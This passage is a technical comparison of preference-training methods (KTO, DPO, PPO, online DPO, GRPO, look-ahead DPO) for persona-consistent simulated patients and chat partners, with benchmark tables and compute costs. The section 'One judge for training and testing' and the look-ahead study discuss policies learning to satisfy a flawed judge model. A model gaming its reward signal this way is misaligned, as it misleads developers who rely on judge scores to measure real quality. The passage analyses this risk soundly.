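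KTO's result is therefore a poor guide to how DPO would have done. To run DPO, the team could have sampled two replies to each message and kept the pairs in which the judge approved only one. After SFT, the patient's lines passed 56% of the time, so about half of the pairs would be usable if the two verdicts were independent ($2\times0.56\times0.44\approx0.49$). The chat partner's lines passed 98% of the time, so only about 4% of its pairs would be usable under the same assumption.

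### Learning from its own conversations

PPO also has an advantage that better labels would not give KTO. SFT and KTO train on conversations written by other models or by an earlier version of the policy. When the trained model generates its own replies, its mistakes become part of the history, and it has had little training in recovering from them. PPO trains on the policy's own conversations, including its mistakes.

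The patient's results at different lengths fit this explanation.

| Turns | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
| 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
| 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

If the patient speaks in half of the turns, has an 18% chance of leaving character at each reply, and never returns to it, the expected scores are 0.57, 0.39, 0.22 and 0.15, which are close to KTO's figures. PPO's figures correspond roughly to a 1% chance per reply. The close fit may be partly luck, since there were only about ten conversations at each length, and the SFT scores fit less well. Still, the calculation shows how a moderate risk at each reply can leave the patient out of character for most of a long conversation. Most persona experiments with DPO would not detect this because they score single replies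 to histories written by people.

### One judge for training and testing

PPO's reward and the final score both came from the same judge model, prompted with the same kind of question. PPO could therefore raise the score by learning to produce outputs that pass the judge, even where its judgements are wrong.

The judge is wrong in some of the published examples. In one, a student who likes to connect ideas from different subjects asks five questions that do this. The judge marked three of them as inconsistent, although its own explanations described all three as fitting the persona. In another, a patient with imposter syndrome feels that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down. The judge marked this as inconsistent because the persona attributes success to luck and doesn't mention a fear of failure, but a counsellor would probably call that fear typical of the condition. A policy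 trained on such verdicts could learn to restate the persona and avoid elaborating on it.

The score also has the opposite bias to the C score. The judge checks for contradictions, so "Nothing special, how about you?" would normally pass. It scores each line separately, so it can't penalise repetition either. One character got a perfect score although almost every line returned to how food brings people together.

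Human ratings could show whether PPO improved anything besides the judge's scores. Abdulhai and colleagues collected ratings of some of the trained models' lines and report that the ratings support the improvement, but they don't publish the scores. On an automatic test of general instruction following, the win rate changed little, from 22.9% before PPO to 22.5% after.

GPT-4o-mini also rated ten conversations per role after PPO. The chat partner scored 96% for coherence, while the patient scored 50% for coherence, 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for informativeness. There are no ratings from before training, so PPO may not have caused the patient's low scores. But one would expect this reward to produce them, because a patient who never changes and reveals little can easily remain consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes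 of mind, though real patients usually respond to something during therapy.

### What the experiment cost

Abdulhai and colleagues report the computing time for one role on H100 or H200 GPUs, Nvidia's high-end chips for AI.

| Step | Time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and scoring the conversations | 2–3 days | 2 | 96–144 |
| SFT | About 0.5 hours | At least 2 | About 1 |
| KTO | About 5 hours | At least 2 | About 10 |
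| PPO | About 10 hours | 3–5 | 30–50 |

Two of the GPUs for PPO ran only the judge. PPO used three to five times as many GPU-hours as KTO, but the difference of 20 to 40 GPU-hours was much smaller than the compute used to prepare the data. PPO doesn't need the stored scores, because the judge scores new replies during training. A developer who wanted only PPO could therefore have skipped part of the most compute-intensive step, and might have used no more compute overall than with KTO.

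DPO would probably have taken about as long to train as KTO, but it would have needed a second reply for each message and a verdict on that reply. DPO therefore needs clearly fewer resources than PPO when the pairs are easy to obtain, as when humans have already written the chosen replies. The difference is much smaller when a 70-billion-parameter judge has to label everything. PPO's remaining disadvantages are then that it needs more GPUs at once and is harder to get running properly.

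### DPO and PPO on general tasks

Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO outside persona dialogue. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives an example with three possible replies, in which DPO minimises its loss but produces a policy that PPO never would.

| Policy | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the data only show that reply 1 is better than reply 2, any model that gives reply 2 zero probability and reply 1 some probability minimises the DPO loss. The remaining probability can go to reply 3, which the reference model never gives. PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this. A real language model gives every reply some probability, so the example is extreme, but likelihood displacement is a milder form of the same problem.

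*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares DPO and PPO using the same starting models and preference data, with up to 60,908 examples. PPO did better on average, scoring 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Instruction following was similar overall. These differences are much smaller than the gap between PPO and KTO for the simulated patient, which is another reason to suspect that something besides offline training hurt KTO's results.

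### Making DPO's pairs during training

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in its use of fresh replies, so a comparison between them doesn't reveal which difference matters. Later work separates the two with online DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The current policy generates several replies to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring reply the rejected one.
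4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the process repeats.

This brings back the reward model and generation during training, but still needs no value model.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. In their offline version, the starting model writes all the replies. In the online version, the current policy writes them at every step. The semi-online version updates the model that writes the replies only once every few steps, so it can generate many replies in parallel. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without a value model. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checks the answers, and for general instructions, where a reward model scores the replies.

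| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | Instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | Instructions (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online and offline DPO use the same loss, but online DPO did better on all three tests, so fresh replies account for the difference. GRPO and online DPO were close in mathematics, and each led on one of the instruction tests. This suggests that where the replies come from matters more than whether training uses the DPO loss or reinforcement learning. Updating the generating model only every 100 steps also gave good results in mathematics (58.9), but it made training on general instructions too unstable.

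Offline DPO still improved the model considerably, whereas KTO did not in the student and patient roles. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that some arguments against offline training concern flaws specific to DPO, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap.

Online DPO has its own practical problems. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training often diverged suddenly, and they reduced this by changing a setting of the Adam optimiser. On general instructions, replies became longer because the reward model favoured length, so they had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. On mathematics, replies sometimes became very short, especially when the reference model stayed frozen. Adding an SFT term didn't help, because the chosen replies were losing little probability without it.

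For a persona model, the semi-online version looks like a reasonable compromise. A developer could generate a batch of conversations with the current model, have a judge label pairs, train on them for a few steps and repeat. Ji and colleagues generate new pairs after each pass through the data, but they don't compare this with training on a fixed set.

### Judging a reply by what follows

Fresh pairs don't solve the problem of replies that do harm only later. A simulated patient's first admission that things might be looking up may seem consistent, but five turns later the patient may be cheerful. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, deal with this by simulating the rest of the conversation before choosing a pair. They train only the therapist, but the method would work the same way for the patient.

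At each turn, the therapist model generates several replies. For each one, the therapist and the simulated patient continue the conversation for five more turns, and a judge scores the result. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.1, the replies that led to them become the chosen and rejected replies. The real conversation then continues from the best reply. With four candidates, each decision takes 24 generated replies, compared with four when the judge scores the candidates immediately.

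Baruch and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for seven rounds of DPO, generating new preference pairs before each round. GPT-3.5 played the patient and served as the judge. The scores are on a five-point scale and averaged over 96 conversations.

| Training | Average score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45 | 43.7 |
| DPO without look-ahead, best round (fourth) | 3.78 | 38.4 |
| DPO without look-ahead, last round | 3.57 | – |
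| DPO with look-ahead, best and last round | 3.98 | 34.4 |

Without look-ahead, the score peaked in the fourth round and then fell. With look-ahead, it was highest in the last round. The two best models didn't differ significantly in overall score (p = 0.08), but they did on the relationship between therapist and patient. The same judge supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so this experiment has the same problem as the simulated-user one. The judge's questionnaire also gives credit for statements such as "The therapist shared its feelings with me", which is an odd goal for an automated therapist. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model will overfit to the judge, and report only a moderate correlation between the judge and human ratings.

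### GRPO for role-play

Recent work on characters has moved towards GRPO. *Living the Novel* (2025) uses it to train characters from novels, with rewards taken from AI-generated preference pairs instead of a trained reward model. Such pairs could also be used for DPO. *CRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO to role-play and reports better character consistency and fewer invented facts. It also cites earlier methods that reward keywords or the right emotion. A keyword reward takes little compute but, like the C score, also rewards out-of-place mentions. *CustomerSim* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for persona adherence still deals with fictional characters in open-ended role-play, whereas simulated customers also have tasks to carry out.

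For each reply with reward $r_i$, GRPO calculates an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If three of four replies pass a yes-or-no check, each passing reply gets an advantage of 0.58 and the failing one gets −1.73. Training then makes the passing replies more likely and the failing one less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. At the pass rates after SFT in the simulated-user experiment, this would happen in about 14% of groups of four for the patient but 92% for the chat partner. Online DPO would have the same difficulty, because it needs a passing and a failing reply to form a pair. For the chat partner, a developer would need a more detailed score that also separates a dull consistent reply from a good one.
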